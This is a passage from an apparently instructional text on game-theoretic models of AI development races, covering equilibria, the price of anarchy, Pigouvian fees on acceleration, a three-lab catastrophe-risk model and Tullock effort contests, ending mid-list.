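When c is 10, a country always raises its payoff by switching to Accelerated, so mutual acceleration is the only pure-strategy equilibrium. When c is 25, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, and a country that leaves either one alone lowers its payoff.

The potential reflects what each country gains from its own switch but not how the switch affects the other country, so it does not measure how well the countries are doing. It is highest at mutual acceleration in both versions, while the joint payoff is highest on Baseline.

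The same construction gives a potential for any symmetric game with two players and two choices, which is another proof that such a game has a pure equilibrium. The boat game has no potential, because four switches lead around its table and back to the starting cell, and each switch gains 40 points for the crew that makes it. A potential would have to rise by 160 points over this loop, but it can have only one value in the starting cell.

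### Supermodular games

In an arms race, each side often has more reason to hurry when the other is hurrying. A game is *supermodular* if a player's gain from speeding up never shrinks when the rival speeds up. The definition has a further condition when a player's choice involves more than one number. Donald Topkis developed the theory in the 1970s, and Xavier Vives, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made it a standard tool in economics around 1990.

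The running game fits, because a country's gain from accelerating is larger by c if its rival accelerates too.

If there are finitely many speeds, we can find an equilibrium by starting both sides at the slowest speed and repeatedly moving each to its best response (the slowest one, if there are several). Neither side can go below the slowest speed, so at first each stays put or speeds up. Each then faces a rival at least as fast as before, so it again stays put or speeds up. Because neither side ever slows down and the speeds have an upper limit, the process ends, and it ends at the slowest equilibrium in the game. Starting both sides at the fastest speed and choosing the fastest best responses leads down to the fastest equilibrium, and any others lie in between.

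This argument doesn't require single-peaked payoffs. Best responses can jump, as long as they jump upwards when the rival speeds up. The trailing boat's response was a problem because it jumped down while the leader's response moved up.

The theory also ranks the equilibria when each player is worse off the faster its rival goes, with the slowest equilibrium best for both. At the slowest equilibrium, player 1 can't gain by switching to the speed it would use in a faster one, and it becomes worse off if its rival then speeds up too. The same argument applies to player 2. In the running game with c = 25, the slowest equilibrium is mutual Baseline.

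With the costs c₁ and c₂ from the last section, the game is supermodular only if c₂ is at most twice c₁, so that the second country to accelerate adds no more to the shared cost than the first did. Above that, each country has less reason to accelerate when the other does, as in chicken. With two players, the theorem still applies if we list one country's choices in reverse order, so that Baseline counts as its "higher" choice. Each country's best response then rises with the other's choice. This doesn't help with the boats, where one crew matches and the other does the opposite, because reversing the order for one crew only swaps their roles.

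### When there is only one

Strict dominance gives the clearest case of a unique equilibrium, as in the running example with c = 10. If deleting strictly dominated strategies, once or repeatedly, leaves each player with a single strategy, those strategies form the game's only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

Hajek (2018), in *An Introduction to Game Theory*, shows that if deleting weakly dominated strategies leaves one pair, that pair is an equilibrium of the original game. A deleted strategy never gives a higher payoff than the one that dominated it, so restoring it gives neither player a reason to deviate. But the pair may not be the only equilibrium, because the deletion can remove others, as it removes mutual Baseline in the running game when c is exactly 16.

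Most races with a continuous range of speeds have no dominant strategy, and there the shape of the best-response curves decides. Multiply the slopes of R₁ and R₂ at the points that follow one another in g(x) = R₁(R₂(x)). The product is the slope of g. If it is always less than 1 in size, raising x by some amount changes g(x) by less than that amount, so g(x) − x falls steadily and can pass through zero only once. The curves cross once, and the players reach the crossing from any starting point if they take turns responding to each other. (For uniqueness alone, a large negative product would do no harm, but then the players' responses might swing back and forth without settling.)

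Hogan (2011), in *A New Sufficient Condition for Uniqueness in Continuous Games*, points out that many models of competition between firms have each firm choose a single number, such as a quantity or a price. Sakos works through one of them. Firms A and B make the same product at a cost of 2 per unit, and the market price is 14 minus their total output. If A makes q_A and B makes q_B, A's profit is

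q_A(14 − q_A − q_B) − 2q_A.

A's marginal profit is 12 − 2q_A − q_B. Setting this to zero gives A's best response, q_A = ½(12 − q_B), and by symmetry B's is q_B = ½(12 − q_A). Each best response is a straight line with slope −½ in the other firm's output, so the product of the slopes is ¼ and the lines cross once, where each firm produces 4 units.

If B starts at zero, A's best response is 6. B responds to that with 3, A with 4.5, and B with 3.75. Each time B moves, its distance from 4 falls to a quarter of what it was. Since each firm's profit is strictly concave in its own output, neither gains by randomising, so both firms producing 4 is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

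### A race with three equilibria

Now take a race in which the value of speed depends strongly on the rival. Player 1 chooses a speed x and player 2 a speed y, both from 0 to 1. Player 1's payoff is

x·(3y² − 2y³) − ½x² − y,

and player 2's is the same with x and y swapped. The expression in brackets is what each unit of player 1's own speed is worth to it. It follows an S-shaped curve, close to 0 while the rival is slow, rising steeply when the rival is at middling speed, and close to 1 when the rival is nearly flat out. The second term is the cost of player 1's speed, and the last is the harm that the rival's speed does to it.

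Player 1's payoff peaks where x = 3y² − 2y³. The game is symmetric, so both players' best-response curves have this same S shape. Because both curves rise, they can cross only where the two speeds are equal. Solving x = 3x² − 2x³ gives three crossings.

| Speed of both players | Slope of each best response | Product of the slopes | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.375 |
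| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The slope test fails at the middle crossing, which is also unstable. If one player starts at a speed of 0.4, the players' successive best responses fall to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10, on the way to zero. If that player starts at 0.6, the best responses rise to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90, on the way to one. Two races with almost identical histories could therefore end at opposite extremes.

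### Rosen's condition

The slope test is awkward when there are many players or when each one chooses several numbers at once, such as a budget for chips and another for safety research. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) proved uniqueness for these games too, under a condition now usually called *diagonal strict concavity*. The abstract's term for a game that meets this condition, "strictly concave game", is easy to misread, because the condition is stronger than strict concavity of each player's payoff in its own choice. The race with three equilibria has payoffs that are strictly concave in each player's own speed, so that property alone does not guarantee uniqueness.

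Let g₁ be the rate at which player 1's payoff rises as it goes a little faster, and g₂ the same for player 2. These rates measure each side's appetite for more speed. Now compare any two different pairs of speeds, and write Δ for the change from one pair to the other. In its simplest form, the condition is

Δx·Δg₁ + Δy·Δg₂ < 0.

If both players speed up, then on balance their appetite for more speed has to shrink. One player may become keener because its rival has sped up, but the dampening effect of the players' own extra speed must outweigh this. (The general version can give the players different weights.)

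To prove uniqueness, suppose there were two equilibria. At the first, neither player gains by changing its speed towards the one it has in the second, so Δx·g₁ + Δy·g₂ is zero or negative there. At the second, neither gains by moving back, so the same sum, with the rates measured there, is zero or positive. Subtracting the first sum from the second makes Δx·Δg₁ + Δy·Δg₂ zero or positive, which contradicts the condition. Sakos gives this argument for a slightly stricter condition, which requires Δx·Δg₁ + Δy·Δg₂ to be below zero by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between the two pairs of speeds.

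The two firms satisfy the condition. If A's output changes by a and B's by b, the sum is −a² − b² − (a + b)², which is negative unless both changes are zero. The race with three equilibria does not satisfy it, because g₁ and g₂ are zero at all three, so the sum between any two of them is zero instead of negative.

Rosen also modelled players who keep adjusting their strategies instead of jumping to a best response, and showed that in a strictly concave game this process settles at the unique equilibrium wherever it starts. This makes the equilibrium a more believable prediction, because the players can find it without working out the whole game.

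### A sharp prediction, but not always a good outcome

When the equilibrium is unique, we can work out the effect of a change in the situation. For example, if the two firms' cost per unit rises from 2 to 5, each firm's equilibrium output falls from 4 to 3. In the race with three equilibria, we can't do this unless we know which equilibrium the players are at and whether the change will move them away from it.

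The prediction's accuracy depends on its assumptions about the players. Hajek had 33 people in a class each pick a whole number from 1 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so nobody has a good reason to pick a higher number. If everyone realises that, nobody has a good reason to pick a number above 45, and so on down to 1. Five people picked 1. The average was about 22, and two people who picked 15 shared the win.

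A unique equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players. In equilibrium, the two firms make 4 units each and earn 16 each, but they would earn 18 each if both made 3. In the running game, raising the shared cost from 10 to 25 makes the equilibrium no longer unique, but only because mutual Baseline, which maximizes the players' combined payoff, also becomes an equilibrium.

The positions of the equilibria can even vary independently of how good they are. Suppose we remove the last term, −y, from one player's payoff in the race with three equilibria, and the corresponding term from the other's. The best responses don't change, since neither player controls its rival's speed. But the payoffs at the three equilibria become 0, 0.125 and 0.5, so the fastest equilibrium goes from worst to best for both players.

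A rule can also improve the outcome while making it harder to predict. In Rosen's games, what one player is allowed to do may depend on what the others do. Suppose a regulator limits the two firms to a combined output of 6. Every way of dividing the 6 units is then an equilibrium, because neither firm can produce more and neither wants to produce less. Each equilibrium gives the firms a joint profit of 36, the most they can earn together, up from 32 without the limit. But there are infinitely many of these equilibria, and each firm would like the larger share.

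## Why equilibrium play can leave joint payoffs below their maximum

In the running game with c = 10, a country that accelerates while its rival stays on Baseline raises its own payoff from 60 to 66 and lowers the rival's from 60 to 34. The country considers only its own payoff, so it accelerates even though the rival's loss is more than four times its own gain.

### A transfer and a loss

A country that accelerates alone shifts k = 16 of expected prize from its rival to itself and makes both countries bear the shared cost c.

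| | Prize | Shared risk | Total | With c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country that accelerates | +k | −c | k − c | +6 |
| Rival | −k | −c | −(k + c) | −26 |
| Both together | 0 | −2c | −2c | −20 |

Someone wins the race at any speed, so the prize column adds up to zero. The risk alone lowers the joint payoff from 120 to 100.

If the second country then accelerates too, it wins back its 16 at the first country's expense, and the joint payoff stays at 100. The *efficiency gap*, which is the joint maximum minus the joint payoff in equilibrium, is 2c, or 20. (In races where speed also costs money, that spending is a further loss.)

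### How large the loss can get

In the running game, the largest losses occur outside the prisoner's dilemma, the case where mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium. That case arises when c is below k, so its gap of 2c is always below 2k, which is 32. A country that accelerates alone bears c itself, so starting a race is worthwhile only when c is low enough.

When c is above 16, the gap at mutual acceleration grows without limit as c rises. It is 50 when c is 25 and 200 when c is 100. But mutual Baseline is also an equilibrium in this range, so the countries suffer this loss only if they fail to coordinate on Baseline.

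The limit of 2k depends on the shared cost being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that each country bears a cost of c₁ if one accelerates and c₂ if both do. Mutual acceleration is then the only equilibrium if k exceeds both c₁ and c₂ − c₁. Under these conditions c₂ can be anything below 2k, so the gap can approach 4k, or 64. For example, if c₁ is 15 and c₂ is 30, each country gains 1 by accelerating, whatever the other does, and each ends up with 30 instead of 60.

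The limit also depends on the countries knowing the cost. If both believe that c is 10 when it is really 100, they will race as in a prisoner's dilemma and lose a combined 200.

### Why smooth games usually have inefficient equilibria

The running game has only two speeds. For games with a continuous range of choices, Dubey proved in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (1983; journal version 1986) that Nash equilibria are usually inefficient.

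In equilibrium, the two competing firms from the last section each make 4 units and earn 16. If firm A cuts its output to 3.9, its own profit falls by only 0.01, because 4 was its best response and a profit curve is nearly flat at its peak. Firm B's profit rises by 0.40, because the market price goes up. If both firms cut to 3.9, each earns 16.38.

The same reasoning applies at almost any equilibrium where the players' choices lie inside their ranges. A small change in one player's choice affects the other player's payoff in proportion to the change, but affects the player's own payoff only in proportion to the square of the change, which is much smaller. So some pair of small changes nearly always helps both players. The argument fails only if one player's choice has no proportional effect on the other's payoff at the equilibrium.

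Dubey's example could describe two flatmates, one controlling the heating and the other the volume of the music, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each has a favourite combination of settings and gets a payoff of minus the squared distance from it. Suppose the first likes heating at 0.3 and music at 0.7, and the second likes heating at 0.7 and music at 0.3. Each sets their own dial to their own taste, so both dials end up at 0.3 and each flatmate gets −0.16. With both dials at 0.5, each would get −0.08. The equilibrium would be efficient only if they preferred the same setting for at least one dial.

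The theorem requires payoffs that are twice differentiable with continuous derivatives, which rules out jumps and kinks. It then holds for an *open and dense* set of games: a game in the set stays there under any small enough change in its payoffs, and an arbitrarily small change can bring any other game into the set. Each game in the set has finitely many equilibria. An equilibrium is efficient if no Pareto improvement exists, and in these games that is possible only if at least one player is at a *vertex*, which for a range of speeds means the slowest or the fastest. An inefficient equilibrium also leaves the joint payoff below its maximum.

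The exception for vertices matters because races often end at one. In the race with three equilibria from the last section, the equilibrium at speed ½ is inside the range and inefficient. The equilibrium at speed 0 is at a vertex and gives the highest possible joint payoff. The equilibrium at speed 1 is also at a vertex, but both players would be better off at speed 0, so an equilibrium at a vertex can still be inefficient.

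In a game given by a payoff table, the vertices are the pure strategies, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the running game's pure equilibria are efficient. To find out, we have to compare the payoffs in the table's cells. The theorem does apply to equilibria in which both sides mix. With c = 25, the running game has one in which each country picks Baseline with probability 0.64 and has an expected payoff of about 45, well below 60.

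### When racing is the best outcome

If acceleration makes both countries better off, c is negative and the race produces the maximum joint payoff. With c = −10, a country that accelerates alone gets 86 and its rival gets 54. If both accelerate, each gets 70, compared with 60 if both stay on Baseline. Accelerating is a dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it leaves both countries better off.

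Abraham and colleagues mention this case in their appendix and call it implausible, because it would mean that unaligned or uncontrolled AGI benefits both countries. That judgment is fair for c as they define it, which counts only harms. But their one-shot game has no term for the benefit of getting the technology sooner. If earlier medicines and cheaper energy were worth 15 to each country, and the added danger reduced each country's payoff by 10, the net c would be −5. Models of races played over time also include low-risk cases in which both firms gain by racing.

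A race can even be too slow. Suppose the country that accelerates alone wins only a quarter of the time, perhaps because its rival learns from its mistakes. Then k is −20. With c = −10, a country that accelerates alone gets 50 and its rival gets 90. Both therefore stay on Baseline and get 60 each, although each would get 70 if both accelerated. Abraham and colleagues call this a "reverse" prisoner's dilemma.

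### Measuring the loss by a ratio

Computer scientists usually measure inefficiency by a ratio instead of a difference. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) measures how much performance the internet loses because its users act selfishly, by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. In its simplest example, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. Choosing a link at random is a mixed equilibrium, but both users pick the same link half the time, so the busier link carries 1.5 units on average. It would carry only 1 if they always used different links, so the ratio is 3/2.

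For payoffs, we can define the *price of anarchy* as the joint maximum divided by the joint payoff of the worst equilibrium. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou first called the price of anarchy the coordination ratio, but the journal version of their paper (2009) uses the name that had since replaced it.

| | Joint maximum | Worst pure equilibrium | Best pure equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
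|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| c = 25 | 120 | 70 | 120 | 1.71 | 1 |

For payoffs, Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, put the equilibrium value in the numerator, which would turn 1.2 into 0.83. They interpret the price of stability as the loss that remains when a central authority can propose an outcome but cannot enforce it. With c = 25, a treaty that proposes Baseline can reach 120. With c = 10, a treaty without penalties can't improve on 100, because each country would break it.

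The ratio works well for quantities with a natural zero, such as travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos give an example from the economist Arthur Pigou, first published in 1920. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers using it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average journey would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. It never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic and a single driver has a negligible effect on travel times.

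### Why the difference is safer

The payoffs of a race between countries have no natural zero. If both countries in the running game also earned 100 from unrelated trade, the ratio for c = 10 would fall from 120/100 to 320/300, or 1.07. If every payoff were 45 lower instead, the ratio would be 30/10, or 3. Neither change affects any decision, and the gap between the two joint payoffs stays at 20. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) makes the same point about traffic control, where shifting all costs by the same constant can distort the ratio by any amount.

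The ratio is not a useful measure when payoffs are zero or negative. In the running game with c = 60, mutual acceleration gives both countries a payoff of zero, so the ratio is infinite. With c = 70 the ratio is −6, which has no sensible meaning. Roughgarden and Tardos avoid this problem by considering only non-negative objectives, but the most dangerous races are the most likely to violate that condition.

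Apt and Schäfer define another measure, the *selfishness level*, as the smallest fraction of the joint payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the joint maximum a pure equilibrium. In the running game with c = 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 6 and lowers the joint payoff by 20, so the selfishness level is 6/20, or 0.3. With c = 25 it is zero. Adding a constant to every payoff or changing the unit for both countries leaves the selfishness level unchanged.

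A more serious difficulty affects the difference as well as the ratio. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) calls two games *strategically equivalent* if each player's payoffs in them differ only by amounts that don't depend on that player's own choice, so players have the same incentives in both. Yet the paper proves that the price of anarchy can grow without limit in games with two players, two strategies each and at most four shared resources, even if every cost is positive and rises with use.

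In the race with three equilibria, for example, removing the harm that each player's speed does to its rival left the best responses unchanged, but the fastest equilibrium went from worst to best. So to work out how wasteful a race is, one has to know how much each side's speed hurts the other as well as how the two sides behave.

### Adding payoffs across players

Even a difference requires both players' payoffs to be in the same unit. If the payoffs are money, we can add them. If they stand for what two governments care about, there may be no common unit. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, argue that ordinary game theory doesn't provide one, because multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number never changes that player's behaviour. In their example, tripling one player's payoffs raises the price of anarchy from 3/2 to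 13/8 while the equilibrium stays the same.

Rescaling one country's payoffs can also change which outcome has the highest joint payoff. With c = 10, country 1 gains 6 by accelerating alone and country 2 loses 26. If country 1's payoffs were given more than 4⅓ times the weight of country 2's, the joint payoff would be highest when country 1 accelerates alone.

Shilov and colleagues prefer to multiply the players' gains instead of adding them. In the running game, this compares 60 × 60 = 3,600 with 50 × 50 = 2,500. Tripling one country's payoffs triples both products, so their ranking doesn't change. But the choice of zero matters again, because each gain has to be measured from some fallback. They use the outcome in which a player gets nothing, and assume that every other outcome is better for every player. That assumption may not hold in a race that could end in catastrophe.

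The Pareto test doesn't require a common unit or a zero point for payoffs. Both countries prefer 60 to 50 on any scale, so mutual acceleration is worse for both, and we don't need to add their payoffs to show it. Roughgarden and Tardos recommend this kind of comparison when payoffs express only preferences. But the test can't rank every pair of outcomes. For instance, a country that has accelerated alone would lose 6 by returning to Baseline, so the test can't rank mutual Baseline above that outcome.

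### Who is left out of the sum

The joint payoff can also be misleading because it includes only the players. In the last section, a regulator limited the two firms to a combined output of 6 units instead of 8, and their joint profit rose from 32 to 36. Economists measure the customers' benefit as the difference between what each unit is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays. With a price of 14 minus total output, this benefit is half the square of total output, so the limit reduced it from 32 to 18, a loss of 14 compared with the firms' gain of 4.

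An agreement among AI companies to slow down could similarly hurt their customers by delaying useful products, but it could also protect people who have no stake in the companies. In the running game with c = 10, suppose that acceleration imposes an expected loss of 40 on the rest of the world. The total loss is then 60, and the two countries' payoffs include only a third of it. If the rest of the world instead gained 40 from earlier technology, acceleration would produce a net gain of 20, even though both countries would lose.

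### Charging for acceleration

One remedy is to charge players for the losses they impose on others. Economists call this a *Pigouvian* fee, after Pigou. On his two roads, a toll worth half an hour on the second road would split the traffic evenly, because with half the drivers on that road, its toll and travel time together would equal the travel time on the first.

In the running game, a country that accelerates alone costs its rival k + c. With c = 10, a fee of 26 makes it bear that loss itself, and its payoff falls from 66 to 40, well below the 60 it gets on Baseline. Smaller fees can also work:

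| Fee for accelerating (c = 10) | Payoff from accelerating alone (60 on Baseline) | Payoff from accelerating against an accelerating rival (34 on Baseline) | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 50 | both accelerate |
| 10 | 56 | 40 | both accelerate, or both on Baseline |
| 17 | 49 | 33 | both on Baseline |
| 26 | 40 | 24 | both on Baseline |

If the fee is above k − c, which is 6 here, a country loses by leaving mutual Baseline. If the fee is above k, which is 16, Baseline is also the better choice against a rival that accelerates, so mutual Baseline becomes the only equilibrium. The second threshold doesn't depend on the danger, c, which cancels out of that comparison.

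With the larger fee, the authority doesn't have to decide beforehand whether acceleration would lower the joint payoff. A country gains k − c by accelerating alone and pays a fee of k + c, so the fee deters it exactly when c is positive. If c were −10, the rival's loss, and therefore the fee, would be only 6, and the country would accelerate because it would gain 26 before paying the fee. A fixed fee of 27 would stop both countries and leave them worse off by a total of 20.

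(The fee has to be the same whatever the rival does. A second country that accelerates costs the first only 16, and if it paid exactly that, it would get 34 either way. Mutual acceleration would then survive as an equilibrium.)

Nobody pays the fee if it works, but if it fails, its effect on the joint payoff depends on where the money goes. Payments between the two countries cancel out in the joint payoff, while sanctions that destroy trade reduce it further. Paying the fee to the rival doesn't weaken the incentive to avoid it, because what a country receives depends only on what its rival does.

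A national government could impose such a fee on companies within its borders, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) therefore proposes a voluntary body that would match AI labs wanting to share chips, data or research results. For each deal, it would charge a fee equal to the expected damage from the speed-up the deal causes. The money would fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Labs would join because arranging and policing a deal on their own would cost more.

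Kapelko acknowledges that the scheme backfires if too much of the funded research makes AI more capable. The scheme has two other weaknesses. The charge applies only to labs that cooperate, so a lab that speeds up without a partner pays nothing. The charge also rises with the size of the possible disaster, so when the danger is greatest it could exceed what a deal is worth to the labs, and they would have no reason to join.

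### How much of an AI race is a fight over the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) similarly separates transfers from losses, but in a more detailed model. Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is none, each lab keeps its own business and one also wins a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

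Going slower leaves more time for safety research. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total danger before a lab accepts it. (The danger here is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, so a reduction of 1% means 0.01 off that sum.) Under a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs, the answer is simply the discount rate r, the cost of waiting a month for the payoff. For a lab deciding alone, it is

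N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = ½, this comes to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the figure under the common rule.

| Part | Formula | Percent a month | Counterpart in the running game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 | a shared benefit of speed |
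| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 | the risk that falls on the rival |
| Contest | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 | the transfer of the prize |

A lab that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% from discounting and 2.5% from better odds of winning, for a total of 2.75%. But it counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the other two thirds fall on its rivals. The lab will therefore wait only if waiting a month reduces the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%.

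| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If we remove the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality accounts for most of the gap.

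These figures describe a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and chose κ to make that share an equilibrium. The contest part is therefore whatever the other two parts leave unexplained, as Gan acknowledges. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though those answers aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

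The common rule's near-halt also depends on the labs' payoffs excluding both customers' benefits and the losses of people outside the industry. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best common share is 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model it doesn't slow the race, since each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

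That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because audits in the model cannot delay a release. The result on safety shares is more informative. If audits pushed every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs would put all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% under a common rule with the same safety share.

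One lab slowing down alone reduces the probability of catastrophe slightly less than that extra safety spending does. If it slows to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%.

A fee on speed could bring a lab's incentive into line with the common rule. Under Gan's condition for a racing lab, the fee would have to be about 2.7% of the lab's expected payoff for each month of earlier arrival. Nearly all of it would offset the lab's incentive to beat the others to the prize, and only about 0.2 percentage points would cover the hazard to the other labs.

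Open source would have the same effect if every lab published its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry, so each would take into account all the danger it adds. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Their releases also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

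## Races in which each side chooses how much effort to spend

Speed is free in the running game, but most competitors have to pay for it, and they don't get the money back if they lose. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model of such a contest in 1980, for players bidding for a political favour. His model has no shared danger, so the losses below come only from the competition.

### A contest decided by shares of effort

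In the Tullock contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If one side spends x and its rival spends e, the first side wins a prize worth V with probability x/(x + e). Its expected payoff is

V·x/(x + e) − x.

If neither spends anything, each has an even chance.

One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by V·e/(x + e)². It pays to add effort until this gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. At that point (x + e)² = V·e, so the best response is

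x = √(V·e) − e,

or zero if e is V or more. With V = 100:

| Rival's effort | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 9 | 16 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 9 | 0 |

A side needs little effort to beat a rival that spends little, and it does better to spend little against a rival that spends a great deal. Its best response therefore rises and then falls as the rival's effort increases, so the contest is not supermodular.

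When each side responds optimally to the other, (x + e)² equals both V·e and V·x, so the two efforts are equal and each is V/4. There is no equilibrium in which a side spends nothing. If neither side spent anything, either could turn an even chance into a certainty with a tiny effort, and if only one side spent nothing, the other would always want to spend a little less. The only equilibrium is therefore for each side to spend 25, win half the time and earn 25 on average.

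In equilibrium, the two sides together spend half the prize, and each has an even chance of winning. Their chances would be the same if each spent 1. Their joint payoff is 50 in equilibrium, 98 if each spends 1, and 100, the maximum, if neither spends anything.

In the running game, first place is worth 100 and second place 20, so V, the difference, is 80. Each country spends 20, which lowers its payoff from 60 to 40.

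Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one side and 50 to the other. Under the same two conditions, each side's effort is proportional to its value for the prize, at 22.2 and 11.1. The joint payoff is 50, compared with almost 100 if the first side always won with negligible effort. Effort accounts for 33.3 of the gap, and the other 16.7 is lost because the side that values the prize less wins it a third of the time.

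The stronger and weaker sides also react differently to a tougher opponent. If the prize becomes worth 80 to the weaker side instead of 50, the stronger side raises its effort from 22.2 to 24.7. If it becomes worth 200 to the stronger side instead of 100, the weaker side cuts its effort from 11.1 to 8. In *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, Jensen (2015) proves that in a broad class of contests, a side with at least an even chance of winning maintains or raises its effort against a tougher opponent, while a side with a lower chance reduces its effort.

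### Who pays for the losing effort

*Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2012) shows that making the winner refund the loser's costs does not change how much either side spends. The winner keeps V − x − e and the loser breaks even, so a side that spends x against a rival's e has an expected payoff of x/(x + e) times (V − x − e). This equals V·x/(x + e) − x, the same as without the refund, so each side still spends V/4.

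In a contest due to Skaperdas and Gan, entrepreneurs borrow the money they spend and go bankrupt if they lose. Each spends V/3 and expects to earn V/3, both more than in the ordinary contest. But the lenders lose the V/3 that the loser cannot repay. After subtracting this loss, the total net gain from a prize of 100 is about 33, compared with 50 in the ordinary contest.

### How decisive effort is

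Spending twice as much as a rival gives a two-thirds chance of winning in the basic contest. In some races it should give much more than that, and in others hardly any advantage. Tullock's general formula for the chance of winning has an exponent R for this:

x^R / (x^R + e^R).

When both sides spend x, one more unit of effort by either raises its expected prize by RV/(4x). Setting this equal to 1 gives an effort of RV/4 each, so together they spend RV/2. With V = 100:

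| R | Chance of winning when spending twice as much as the rival | Effort of each side | Payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 59% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 89% | 75, but not an equilibrium | −25 |

At R = 2 the two sides together spend the whole prize, and each would do just as well by spending nothing. Each side's payoff also has two peaks. Against a rival that spends 50, a side gets zero by spending either nothing or 50, but it loses 5 by spending 25, because half the rival's effort wins only 20% of the time. This violates the single-peak condition, without which a continuous game may have no pure equilibrium.

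When R is above 2, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. If both sides spend RV/4, neither gains from spending slightly more or slightly less, but each loses money on average and would rather drop out. If one did, its rival would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the first side would come back in. Unequal positive efforts can't be an equilibrium either, because the two sides' best-response conditions can both hold only if their efforts are equal.

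If the formula held at R = 3, two players would together spend 150% of the prize, a possibility Tullock worried about at length. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, prove that players do not spend more than the prize on average in any equilibrium, pure or mixed, because each can guarantee a payoff of at least zero by staying out. They cite a 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt with a prize of 8 dollars and R = 3. The formula predicted spending of 6 dollars each, but people spent 3.34 dollars each, or 84% of the prize between them.

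Pure equilibria can reappear if effort can only be chosen in large increments. In one example from Baye and colleagues, the smallest positive effort equals half the prize. Both sides spending nothing is then an equilibrium even with R = 3, because a side that alone makes the smallest effort gains half the prize but spends the same amount.

Nobody knows R for the AI race, but Gan's scenario with three labs implies a value. A lab there that cuts its research from 50% to 25% of its computing power finishes the takeoff period in 22.1 months instead of 18. With the sensitivity Gan fitted, a rival that stays at 50% then has odds of about 1.36 to 1 in its favor against that lab, which corresponds to an R of about 0.45. In a two-sided Tullock contest with that R, effort would use up only 22% of the prize. Gan's labs race hard anyway, because the model leaves out what they lose by not using the same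 chips to serve customers. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* uses Tullock's formula differently. In its leading example, the formula gives each firm's share of the profits at any moment instead of its chance of winning them all.

### When the higher effort always wins

As R grows, the contest approaches an *all-pay auction*, in which the side that spends more always wins and both sides lose what they spent. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, go through the possible outcomes to show that none is a pure equilibrium. With two sides and a prize of 100:

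- If both spend different positive amounts, the lower one is wasting its money and should spend nothing.
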